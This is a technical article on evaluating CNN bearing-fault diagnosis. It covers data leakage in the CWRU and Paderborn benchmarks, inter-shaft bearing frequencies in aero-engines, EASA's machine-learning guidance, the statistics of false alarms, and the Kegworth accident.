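The experiment shows that a short window contains enough information to identify a bearing, and that a network will learn to use this information if the labels depend on it. It does not show which differences between bearings the networks used. They may have responded to a real difference in the damage, since two pits engraved by hand are never identical, or to a difference in mounting. The experiment also does not show that a network trained on fault types relies on the identity of the bearing, since it might have learned the fault as well. Finding that out requires testing the network on bearings that were not in its training data.

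### Accuracy on new bearings

*Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) tested CNNs by splitting the data by pit size, because each size means a different bearing. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports that accuracy over seven classes was 95 percent when the data was split by load and 53 percent when it was split by size. Older classifiers also lose accuracy. Rosa and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), where a Naive Bayes classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.5 percent.

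Matania and colleagues gave two simple classifiers four statistics of each window, such as its mean and variance. On CWRU data, the classifiers were close to 90 percent accurate when windows were split at random between training and test sets. When all recordings of a given fault were kept in the same set, the classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class in the training data.

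In these comparisons, holding bearings back for the test leaves fewer for training, which should make a network do worse even if it never used a shortcut. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each network once and changed only the test data. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a random window with a given fault scores higher for that fault than a random window without it. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows averages over the fault types for a CNN that takes the raw signal as input.

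| Dataset | Later part of the training recordings | Training bearings in another condition | New bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% |
| Paderborn (worn bearings) | 98.6% | 86.9% | 54.3% |
| University of Ottawa | 99.9% | 90.2% | 87.3% |

Within each row the weights of the networks are the same, so a lack of training data cannot explain the differences. The Ottawa result supports the idea that the networks recognise bearings. That dataset contains each of its 20 bearings in a healthy state and again with weak and with strong damage, so recognising the bearing doesn't reveal whether it is healthy. It is also the dataset on which new bearings cost the least. (The middle column for Ottawa refers to a more severe stage of damage on the same bearing.)

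The CWRU figure should be read with some caution because each network in that experiment learned from just three recordings, and the new bearings also had pits of a different size. But the result hardly changed when Vieira and colleagues trained on twelve damaged bearings and tuned the settings. The CNN still reached only 63.2 percent from the raw signal, and 74.5 percent from the envelope spectrum. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 85.1 percent with features that included the envelope's strength at the characteristic fault frequencies.

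On the Paderborn data, the envelope spectrum raised the CNN's score from 55.1 to 79.6 percent. Even then, with the threshold set to catch 90 percent of outer-ring faults, the network gave a false alarm on 60 percent of the windows without such a fault.

Vieira and colleagues also show with artificial data why a classifier would prefer the shortcut. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features rise by 1.5 when the bearing is faulty, and 48 others each mark one particular bearing with a value of 8. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule that uses only the three fault features averages them and compares the result with 0.75. Its accuracy is

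$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)\approx 0.903,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above this ceiling, which it could do only by using the marks. On new bearings, a shallow decision tree did better than logistic regression once training included at least four bearings. A researcher who relied on the leaky test would have chosen the worse model.

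Some studies report good results on new bearings. The original Paderborn paper reported 98.3 percent accuracy with separate bearings, although Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce such results. A CNN that Decker and colleagues trained on artificial damage found most of the real faults in other bearings, but a detection rate alone does not show how many healthy bearings a network would flag as faulty. A CNN can evidently learn something that carries over to new bearings, but a high score on a random split does not show whether a particular CNN has done so.

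### Changes of speed, load and machine

Many papers test on a load that was missing from the training data and present this as a test of generalisation. On the CWRU data this test is very easy, because the shaft speed barely changes between no load and full load and the bearings stay the same. The CNN of Vieira and colleagues lost no accuracy on it.

The Paderborn conditions differ more, with speeds of 900 and 1,500 revolutions per minute and radial forces of 400 and 1,000 newtons. Testing under a new condition lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 12 points, and testing on new bearings lowered it by another 33. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when the working condition changed.

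Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, set up six fixed tests on the two datasets. Three use CWRU data and change the load, the measurement setup or the pit size. The other three use Paderborn data and change the operating condition, the origin of the damage (from artificial to real) or the bearing. The networks were close to perfect on some tests and did much worse on others, so whether a network works under changed conditions can depend on which condition changes. Some results also depended on the random start of training, so Knap and colleagues repeated the final runs with three seeds.

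None of these figures covers a new machine. On a different machine, the housing, its resonances and the path to the sensor change along with the bearing. Vieira and colleagues set this case aside as a harder problem that may need special training techniques. Even on one machine, a list of speeds and loads may not capture every relevant difference between recordings. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* argues that recordings can differ in ways beyond the usual part model, operating condition and sensor location, and that these differences can also leak between training and test data.

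### Do researchers still split at random?

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found the problem in 40 of 41 CWRU studies from 2008 to 2020, and rigorous splits in only six of 55 bearing papers from 2020 to 2024. They then examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested on a single dataset. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually load, and one did not explain its split. None separated the training bearings from the test bearings, and the papers reported accuracies from above 94 to 100 percent. The sample is small, but ten of the papers were drawn at random from a leading journal in the field, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*.

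The practice continued in 2026. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) divides 9,259 CWRU windows into 6,481 for training and 2,778 for testing, and 20,435 Paderborn windows into 14,304 and 6,131. Both splits are 70:30 to the nearest window, which would be unlikely if the data had been divided by whole bearings. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) uses windows of 256 readings that start every 250 readings, so neighbouring windows share six readings. It divides the data 70:15:15 into training, validation and test sets. If that split is random, some readings occur in both training and test data.

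### What a careful test can do without an explanation

Someone who doubts that interpretability matters can fairly point out that nobody needed to explain a network to discover any of this. Hendriks and colleagues only changed the split, and the accuracy fell by 42 points. A test on new bearings, preferably on new machines, measures what an operator wants to know and works for any model, however opaque. This argument applies to most published accuracies, so a researcher who reports 99 percent on a random split should repeat the test on other bearings before trying to explain the network.

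Careful tests need many bearings, but the public datasets have few. Vieira and colleagues had two Paderborn bearings per class in each test set, and the scores for new bearings had a standard deviation of 18 points across different choices of test bearings. Proving a low miss rate takes many more fault cases than that.

The shortage is worst for healthy bearings. Matania and colleagues note that a maintenance manager will replace the whole bearing whichever part has failed, so what matters is whether it is healthy. CWRU is especially poor for testing this because it has only one healthy pair. To get around the problem, Rosa and colleagues put all the healthy recordings in the test set and train a separate detector for each fault type, using recordings of the other faults as negative examples.

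A shortcut can also remain when the data are split by bearing. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that is present in every faulty recording and absent from every healthy one. Rosa and colleagues report that the healthy recordings in the CWRU data exist only at 48,000 readings a second, while many of the faulty ones have 12,000, so they convert the healthy ones to the lower rate. Without that step, a healthy window of 1,024 readings would last a quarter as long as a faulty one recorded at the lower rate. A network could learn to tell the two apart by this difference in time scale, which would work just as well on new bearings from the same dataset.

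### What an explanation could add

An explanation could reveal that the network relies on a shortcut also present in the test data. Whatever the test score, an engineer would distrust the network if they learned that its decision depended on a hum at a frequency that no part of the machine produces.

Interpreting a network could also show why it failed. Matania and colleagues cite Liefstingh and colleagues at the bearing manufacturer SKF, who found that a model for judging fault severity had learned features of the test rig's transfer function, which describes how the structure alters vibration between the bearing and the sensor. They could not have found this from a poor test score. Knowing the cause, a developer can record the same faults in several mountings instead of collecting more data from the same one.

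For one of their failed CWRU networks, Vieira and colleagues took the 15 internal features with the largest weights for each fault type and compared their values across recordings. The values were nearly the same for one bearing at all four loads, but inconsistent for other bearings with the same inner- or outer-race fault. The network had perfect scores on its training bearings at other loads, but on new bearings it scored 94.8 percent for inner-race faults and 53.9 percent for outer-race faults.

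Explanations would not reveal a shortcut that lies where an engineer expects to find the fault. The mounting affects the strength and exact frequency of the housing's ringing, so a network might identify the bearing by its resonance. A heat map over frequency could then highlight the same band for this network as for one that measures the rate of the blows, and an engineer would accept both. Telling the two apart would require a test on new recordings, either of the same bearing after remounting or of a different bearing with the same fault in its place.

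## What do aero-engine and helicopter monitoring demand of a diagnosis?

On the CWRU rig, an analyst can calculate every fault frequency from a single shaft speed. An aero-engine has two or more shafts turning at different speeds, and its sensors sit on the outer casing, far from the bearings. Recordings of its bearing failures are rare. Aviation law also requires anyone who wants to rely on a diagnosis to first show an authority how far it can be trusted.

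### A bearing between two shafts

Most turbofan engines have two shafts, one inside the other. The low-pressure shaft drives the fan, and the high-pressure shaft around it turns faster. Some engines have an inter-shaft bearing between them, with one ring on each shaft, so neither ring stands still. Let $f_i$ and $f_o$ be the speeds of the inner and outer ring, and let $r=(d/D)\cos\alpha$. The cage speed is then a weighted average of the two,

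$$f_c=\frac{f_i}{2}(1-r)+\frac{f_o}{2}(1+r).$$

The balls pass a pit at the difference between the speed of the cage and that of the damaged ring, so the two fault frequencies are

$$\text{outer ring: }\frac{n}{2}\,|f_i-f_o|\,(1-r),\qquad \text{inner ring: }\frac{n}{2}\,|f_i-f_o|\,(1+r).$$

If the outer ring stands still, these are the BPFO and BPFI of an ordinary bearing. If both rings turn, the fault frequencies are proportional to the difference between the two shaft speeds. Suppose a bearing with the proportions of the CWRU one sits between shafts that turn 100 and 150 times a second. The rolling elements strike a pit in its outer ring 3.585 × 50, or about 179, times a second. If the pilot adds thrust and the speeds rise to 110 and 155, the difference shrinks to 45 and the fault frequency falls to 161 Hz, even though both shafts turn faster. In an engine whose shafts turn in opposite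 directions, the speeds add, and the same pit at the original speeds would be struck 896 times a second. An analyst therefore needs both shaft speeds to calculate the fault frequency. A CNN that receives only acceleration readings has to infer the speeds from the vibration or classify the fault without them.

Inner-ring and outer-ring damage also look more alike in an inter-shaft bearing than on a test rig, where only inner-ring damage produces side peaks in the spectrum. When the load on an inter-shaft bearing has a fixed direction, damage to either ring produces side peaks, and only their spacing, which equals the rotation speed of the damaged ring, shows which ring is damaged.

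Changes in thrust blur these patterns. If the difference in shaft speed grows by 6 turns per second every second, the outer-ring frequency in this example moves by about 21 Hz during a one-second recording, and its peak spreads over a band that wide. A shorter recording limits the drift but separates neighbouring frequencies less well. Analysts avoid this blurring by resampling the signal at equal steps of rotation instead of time. For an inter-shaft bearing, they need to know the rotation of one shaft relative to the other, which requires a speed sensor on each shaft.

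In an aero-engine, the sensor is also far from the inter-shaft bearing, whereas the CWRU motor's accelerometer is on the housing that holds the bearing's outer ring. Vibration from an inter-shaft bearing has to cross a shaft, another bearing and the supporting structure, and it reaches the casing weakened and mixed with vibration from blades, gears and combustion. Helicopter gearboxes pose a similar problem. Their planet gears, with the bearings inside them, travel around a central gear, so the path to a fixed sensor changes during every turn.

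Public recordings from inter-shaft bearings are scarce. The Harbin Institute of Technology has released a set from a modified aero-engine with deliberately damaged bearings. Such data can show whether a network handles two shaft speeds, but not how it would perform on natural damage in an engine installed on an aircraft. Randomly splitting the windows into training and test sets would also leak information between the sets, as with the CWRU data.

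### What the rules require of vibration monitoring

For large turbojet aeroplanes, the European certification specification CS 25.1305 and the matching US regulation require a cockpit indicator of rotor unbalance, but do not require the system to recognise a damaged bearing. An unbalanced rotor shakes the engine once per turn, so a filter that follows the shaft speed is enough to detect it.

The helicopter rules come closer to diagnosis. When a manufacturer of large helicopters seeks approval for vibration health monitoring of the rotors and their drive system, CS 29.1465 requires the monitoring system to provide a reliable means of detecting the chosen failure modes early. European operating rules also require such monitoring on many helicopters that carry passengers offshore. Neither rule prescribes a particular kind of algorithm.

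A diagnosis must meet stricter demands when an operator seeks maintenance credit, which means using the output of a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) to replace, postpone or change an established maintenance task. The HUMS may then be the only means of finding a crack, whereas without credit the ordinary inspections continue and a HUMS error removes no existing protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the procedure for obtaining credit in Advisory Circular 29-2C, which is guidance, not law. The applicant assesses what could happen if the chain from the sensor to the maintenance decision failed, and supplies evidence appropriate to the severity of those consequences, such as service experience or tests with deliberately introduced faults.

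Guidance for large aeroplanes classifies failures by the severity of their possible outcome. Each class has a maximum average rate per flight hour and, through industry standards, a development assurance level from A to E, which sets how rigorously developers must specify, review and test the software. The 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), used these levels to limit machine learning. EASA expected to accept neural networks only at the lower levels at first, because it had little experience with its own guidance and lacked ways to show compliance with the harder objectives.

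| Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Machine learning that EASA would accept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | None |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | None |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Supervised (trained on labelled data) |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | Supervised and unsupervised |

A CNN trained on labelled faults uses supervised learning. If it were the only protection against the loss of a helicopter's main gearbox, it would belong in the top row, where EASA would not accept it. It could be used where a missed fault has milder consequences or where other safeguards remain.

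### How many faults a test would need

Suppose that a network misses a fraction $p$ of all faults. The chance that it catches every one of $n$ independent faults is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who observe no misses can rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more with 95 percent confidence once this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

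The 3 comes from $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a hundred takes 299 faults without a miss, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes 2,995. If the network misses one fault during the test, the number needed for one in a thousand rises to about 4,700.

Independent faults are separate instances of damage, in different bearings and preferably on different machines. Matania and colleagues counted 26 distinct faults in the Paderborn data and 12 in the CWRU data. A network that caught all 26 without training on any of them could still have a true miss rate of nearly 11 percent. For the 12 CWRU faults, the upper limit is 22 percent. Treating the 2,493 Paderborn recordings as independent would give a limit of 0.12 percent, about ninety times too low.

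A miss rate of one in a thousand is a plausible requirement for a dangerous fault. Imagine a gearbox crack that occurs once in a million flight hours and that would bring the helicopter down if nobody found it. To keep such accidents below one in a billion flight hours, a monitoring system with no other safeguard behind it may miss at most one crack in a thousand. An operator who waited for 3,000 such cracks to occur in service would wait three billion flight hours. The wait doesn't depend on how rare the crack is. If cracks occur at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, collecting $3/p$ of them takes

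$$\frac{3}{p\,\lambda}$$

hours, and $p\lambda$ is the permitted accident rate. A rarer crack allows a higher miss rate, but the cases also arrive more slowly.

Engineers can shorten the wait by damaging parts on purpose, if the artificial faults resemble real ones. The three networks that Decker and colleagues trained on artificial damage all missed more faults on bearings with real wear, and more tests on artificial damage would not have revealed this.

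Nobody can test conventional flight software for a billion hours either. Regulators instead control how developers write it, so that every line can be traced to a requirement, but the weights of a CNN cannot be traced this way.

### EASA's concept of learning assurance

In the concept paper, EASA proposes learning assurance, asking developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model generalises and is robust. Developers must also define the model's intended operating conditions and show that their data represent them. For a network that diagnoses an engine, these would have to include the speeds of both shafts, the thrust, the sensor positions and the engine type.

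The guidance covers maintenance systems that support tasks meant to detect or prevent unsafe conditions in time, such as inspections a manufacturer makes mandatory for airworthiness. It also covers systems that support tasks which could make an aircraft unsafe if done badly. A network given credit against a gearbox inspection would fall into the first group. The two worked examples for maintenance concern corrosion and detecting damage in images, and none of the paper's examples deals with vibration.

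EASA defines AI explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Its concept paper divides explainability by who needs the explanation.

### Explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators

Developers, certification authorities and safety investigators need detailed insight into the model. Under objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09, the applicant identifies these people and establishes what they need to know. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output and help detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour. A network that identifies a bearing by how it was mounted would show both bias and unintended behaviour.

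The applicant then chooses methods. The methods EASA lists for CNNs include pictures of the filters, inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and saliency maps. EASA notes that the list is illustrative and fits image recognition in particular. An applicant with a vibration network could not simply adopt it, because pictures of filters and strongly activating inputs show little about the evidence the network uses.

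Several objectives concern the limits of the model. The system should indicate its level of confidence, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04). Softmax scores may not meet this objective, because they can be high even for a fault outside the network's classes. The system should also check that its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution (EXP-05). Checking only the range would be weak for an engine, because each shaft speed may be normal even if the combination never occurred in training.

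EXP-09 requires a recording that lets people later explain what the system did. For accident investigations, EASA expects enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. A vibration network's input is the signal itself, so the recording would have to include the signal as well as the diagnoses. At 48,000 two-byte readings a second, one sensor produces about 346 megabytes an hour.

EASA does not treat explanations as a replacement for this other evidence. Its concept paper calls explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they must deal with the remaining risk another way. An applicant could therefore get approval for a network that nobody fully understands, if its use is limited enough.

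### Explanations for the maintenance engineer

EASA treats the maintenance engineer as the end user in maintenance, just as the pilot is in the cockpit. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover explanations for these users, which can be simpler but must help them act. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that such an explanation might include the reasoning steps and the weight of each factor, the circumstances the system took into account, the sources of its data and the background to its training.

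An engineer cannot judge from the message "outer-ring damage, score 0.94" whether to remove the engine, so it would not pass this test. A message would pass if it reported that the envelope spectrum has peaks at the outer-ring frequency for the current shaft speeds, well above their healthy level, and if the network had used those peaks to reach its diagnosis.

An explanation's detail and timing should suit the task. Pilots in an emergency can take in very little, but a maintenance engineer often has hours and can ask for more, so the engineer's explanation can be much more detailed. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA describes a possible way to comply with most of the other demanding objectives, but not with this one. This gap matters because an explanation can meet the requirements for clarity, timing and detail and still misdescribe the network.

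EASA lists explanations as one of several influences on trust, along with the user's experience and the system's reliability. It also notes that an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase trust.

The concept paper asks for special explanations to end users only from Level 1B upwards. Level 1A systems help a person to acquire or analyse information, and Level 1B systems help a person to make a decision. A network that picks out unusual recordings for an analyst to study would be Level 1A, and one that recommends removing an engine would be Level 1B. One that names a fault falls somewhere in between, and EASA tells applicants to choose the higher level when in doubt. A manufacturer could avoid having to explain a diagnosis to the mechanic by presenting it as mere information, but the explanations for developers and certifiers apply at every level. Their extent depends mainly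 on the severity of a possible failure.

A person must also sign for the work. The European regulation on continuing airworthiness, No 1321/2014, assumes that people close maintenance tasks and release the aircraft to service. EASA expects Level 1 systems to fit this arrangement without changes to the regulation, but considers systems that decide on their own incompatible with the arrangement, because an aircraft would then stay in service until the system withdrew it. If the person signing cannot judge the diagnosis, the signature is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

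### When someone else verifies the output

A newer paper, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), written for the September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, proposes matching the assurance effort to both the risk and the degree of reliance on a tool, which might avoid some of these demands. Under this proposal, tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

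For fault diagnosis, the word "fully" matters because a report of no damage is also a diagnosis. If a network screens 1,000 gearboxes and reports damage in 20, mechanics who open those 20 verify every alarm but leave the other 980 diagnoses unchecked, including any missed faults. To verify those as well, the operator would have to keep the inspections that the network might have replaced. The exemption therefore suits a network that runs beside an established programme, for example by suggesting which gearbox to open first, but not one that earns maintenance credit by reducing inspections.

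"Independently" also rules out some convenient checks. A second CNN trained on the same recordings could have learned the same shortcut, so its agreement would prove little. Envelope analysis with separately measured shaft speeds would be a better check for faults that produce regular impacts, although it can miss other damage and depends on the same sensor.

### What is binding and what is still a proposal

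As of December 2026, EASA's documents on machine learning indicate what it will ask of applicants, but most have no legal force.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014, continuing airworthiness | 2014 | Binding, with no special rules for machine learning |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Binding, reaches aviation through changes to the EU's basic aviation regulation |
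| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal, comments closed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, comments closed |
| Further proposal for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published by 10 September 2026 |

The concept paper has no legal force, but EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, so its guidance can become a requirement for that applicant.

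In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposes a framework for trustworthy AI that responds to the Artificial Intelligence Act. In comments to the trade press reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described a cautious start with a limit on how critical AI systems may be. Systems could not keep learning in service, and developers would have to update their models offline through documented changes. The proposal also calls for training, validation and test data that are independent of each other and representative of the conditions of use. A random split of windows from the same recordings would be hard to defend under such a rule.

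The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers black-box systems unsuitable aboard aircraft and in safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their processing. Read literally, this would exclude almost any ordinary CNN from maintenance work, including one that sorts recordings for a human analyst. EASA's approach can allow such uses and adjusts its demands to the risk.

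The November proposal is general, and its effect on engine and helicopter maintenance depends on the next proposal, which will apply the framework to particular areas. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for that next proposal. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it had not yet appeared, that comments on the general proposal had closed in March, and that EASA's responses were still outstanding. EASA's terms of reference for the work include maintenance organisations among those affected.

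The draft third issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August, and in early December its consultation page still described the draft as proposed.

Industry standards are also unfinished. In February 2026, Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems, because existing standards assume that developers work from requirements and not from data. They expected a joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to appear during 2026. They also point out that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools and methods to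 meet them, so an applicant has to argue that a particular explanation method is good enough.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a regulation. It favours working within existing safety requirements and starting with low-risk uses. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. For a helicopter operator seeking maintenance credit, the established guidance on HUMS remains more concrete, and it requires evidence from real or deliberately introduced faults whether the diagnosis comes from a CNN or from envelope analysis.

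## What happens when an alarm comes without a reason?

When a monitoring system raises an alarm, somebody has to decide what to do with the machine, usually before anyone knows whether it is damaged. If the machine is an aircraft, the pilots can carry on, divert or land at once. On the ground, the engineer who signs the aircraft back into service can keep it in the hangar, open the engine or gearbox, or release it and monitor it over the next few flights. To choose well, the engineer needs to know which part the alarm concerns, how far the reading is from normal, how fast that kind of damage grows, and which inspection would confirm the damage.

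Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, reprints an ordinary example from an airliner's technical log. On 11 December 1988, the pilots noted that the right engine's vibration reading had risen to about 3.2, on a scale that ends at 5, when they reduced power for the descent, and had then dropped to 0.5. The engineers ran the monitor's built-in test, found nothing wrong and let the aircraft fly on while crews watched the gauge. After two more reports, they removed, cleaned and lubricated the fan blades and ran a vibration survey. The next flight went smoothly, and they closed the entry.

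The engineers could respond step by step because they knew which engine was involved, when the vibration appeared and how it compared with the limit. If they had been given only a fault class and a score, they could not have worked out whether to test the sensor, clean the blades or remove the engine.

If an alarm points to a particular part, a regulator can decide some of the response in advance. For the Airbus H160 helicopter, EASA requires operators to check HUMS data at set intervals for the bearings of the swashplate, which passes the pilot's control movements to the turning rotor. In one condition, operators must test the bearing before the next flight.

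### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 recording in 10,000 comes from a machine with a fault, and a network raises an alarm on 99 percent of the faulty recordings and 1 percent of the healthy ones. A million recordings then divide as follows.

| | Faulty | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

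In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of recordings are faulty, the network detects a fraction $d$ of them, and it raises a false alarm on a fraction $a$ of the healthy ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+a\,(1-\pi)}=\frac{99}{10{,}098}\approx 0.0098.$$

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, but the absence of an alarm is very informative, since only 1 of the 989,902 recordings without one is faulty.

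This problem doesn't show up in public test data because faults are common there. In the ten-class CWRU task, nine classes are damaged bearings. If each class has the same number of windows, 99.9 percent of the alarms from a network with the same two error rates would be correct.

Even catching all 100 faults would leave the share of real alarms just under 1 percent, because almost all the alarms come from healthy machines. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule used earlier to find how many faults a test needs, showing such a rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent healthy recordings with no false alarms. The networks in the previous tests were far from this level. At the 60 percent false-alarm rate that Vieira and colleagues measured at 90 percent detection, about 1 alarm in 6,700 would be real if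 1 recording in 10,000 had a fault.

An operator cannot ignore alarms just because most of them are false. If opening a gearbox costs $c$ and missing a fault costs $L$, opening it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is greater than $c/L$. If that chance is 1 percent, opening the gearbox is worthwhile whenever a missed fault costs more than 100 inspections, as a helicopter crash does. The operator would then open about 100 healthy gearboxes for each damaged one. Mechanics may also reassemble a gearbox wrongly after an inspection, so $c$ includes some risk of causing an accident.

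Waiting for a second recording is one way to separate real alarms from false ones. If errors in the two recordings were independent, requiring an alarm on both would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a network that raises a false alarm over how a healthy bearing sits in its housing will do so again on the second recording.

A reason can act as a second test. In a hypothetical example, explanations show that the network relied on peaks at a characteristic fault frequency in 95 percent of real alarms and 2 percent of false ones. An engineer who opened only the machines flagged for that reason would find 94 faults in 294 inspections, about one in three. The other 9,804 alarms would include five faults, so they would still need a cheaper check. To be useful as a test, an explanation has to differ between real and false alarms. A heat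 map that highlights the same resonance in both leaves the chance of a fault at 1 percent, however convincing it looks.

### The vibration gauges at Kegworth

The airliner in the December log crashed near the English village of Kegworth on 8 January 1989, on a flight from London to Belfast. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died. The accident involved no neural network. It is relevant here because an instrument was working, but the pilot in command had learned from older versions to give it little attention.

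Each engine of the Boeing 737-400 had two vibration sensors. The monitoring system filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of either of the engine's two shafts, and a small pointer in the cockpit showed the larger of the two remaining values. A reading of 5, the top of the scale, meant vibration that people on board should be able to feel but that should not by itself endanger the engine.

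As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and a smell of burning reached the cockpit. According to the investigators' tests, the left engine's vibration gauge would have reached its maximum within about two seconds, and it stayed there for about three minutes. The right engine's readings stayed normal. When the commander asked which engine was causing trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander ordered him to throttle back the right engine.

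The shuddering stopped at that moment. Trimble attributes this to coincidence, because the crew had just disconnected the automatic throttle, which allowed the left engine to recover from its surging. The pilots took it as confirmation of their diagnosis. They shut down the right engine 2 minutes and 7 seconds after the vibration began, with the left gauge still at its maximum. When they added power for the approach, the left gauge went to the top of the scale again. The left engine failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and they could not restart the right one in time.

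Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading. The commander said that he rarely included the vibration gauges when he scanned the instruments, because he believed they were prone to false readings. This belief was reasonable for older aircraft. Early gauges responded to a broad range of frequencies and often gave high readings when an aircraft took off from an uneven runway. Operators removed them from several aircraft types, including Concorde and the Boeing 707. When the FAA made vibration indicators compulsory in 1974, it acknowledged that the detectors were less reliable than the engines they monitored.

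The filter in the 737-400 had removed much of this problem, but the commander's training on the aircraft had not drawn his attention to this. He had also never practised an emergency in which the gauge helped to identify the failing engine. Boeing had issued a bulletin in March 1988 with a procedure for readings above 4 accompanied by airframe vibration, and British Midland had sent it to its 737 pilots.

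The accident does not show that distrust alone caused the mistake. Trimble lists five factors that contributed to the crew's response: the unfamiliar combination of symptoms, the crew's haste, their failure to take in the instrument readings, the coincidence with the shuddering, and the lack of any report to the cockpit about flames that people in the cabin had seen. Distrust of the gauges is not among them. The first officer also missed the reading, although he had never flown jets before joining the 737 fleet and so had no experience of the old gauges.

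The gauge was also hard to notice. Its pointer was a short bar of light beside an oil-quantity figure of the same colour, and no warning lit up when the reading reached the maximum. Trimble thought the pilots would probably not have made the error if the gauges had included a visual warning of which engine was vibrating excessively. The lesson about credibility is therefore limited, but it is still important that years of false readings had led an experienced pilot to stop consulting a gauge that was correct on the day he needed it.

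This is why we need to distinguish a user's trust, which is their belief about how far they can rely on a system, from the system's trustworthiness, which is how far they actually can. Better filtering made the gauges more trustworthy, while the commander's trust still reflected his experience of earlier ones. Whether trust is well founded also depends on the circumstances. In two bird strikes involving engines of the same family, crews felt vibration well before the gauge displayed it. Trimble explains that these engines respond weakly to a small imbalance near take-off speed. A low reading after a bird strike would therefore not prove that the engine was undamaged, although a pilot would be right to rely on a high reading after losing part of a blade.

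### Alarms in service today

False alarms remain a problem in airline maintenance. According to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. As in the example above, a higher alarm threshold means fewer inspections but more missed faults.

Helicopter operators have longer experience of vibration monitoring, with both successes and failures. Aerossurance's *HUMS Vibration Health Monitoring Success* describes an Australian case from 2015 in which a vibration alert on an Airbus H225 led engineers to a part they could measure. They found wear beyond the permitted limit in the main rotor head and replaced a damper.

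AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* describes how the HUMS of a North Sea helicopter recorded several readings above the limit for a tail rotor bearing on 27 December 2016. During overnight maintenance, an engineer noticed an anomaly in the bearing energy of the tail gearbox but did not identify the readings above the limit. The next day the helicopter had an accident at an offshore platform. Limits on vibration readings are far easier to interpret than a CNN, but even then a reason in the data is of little use unless it reaches the person making the decision.

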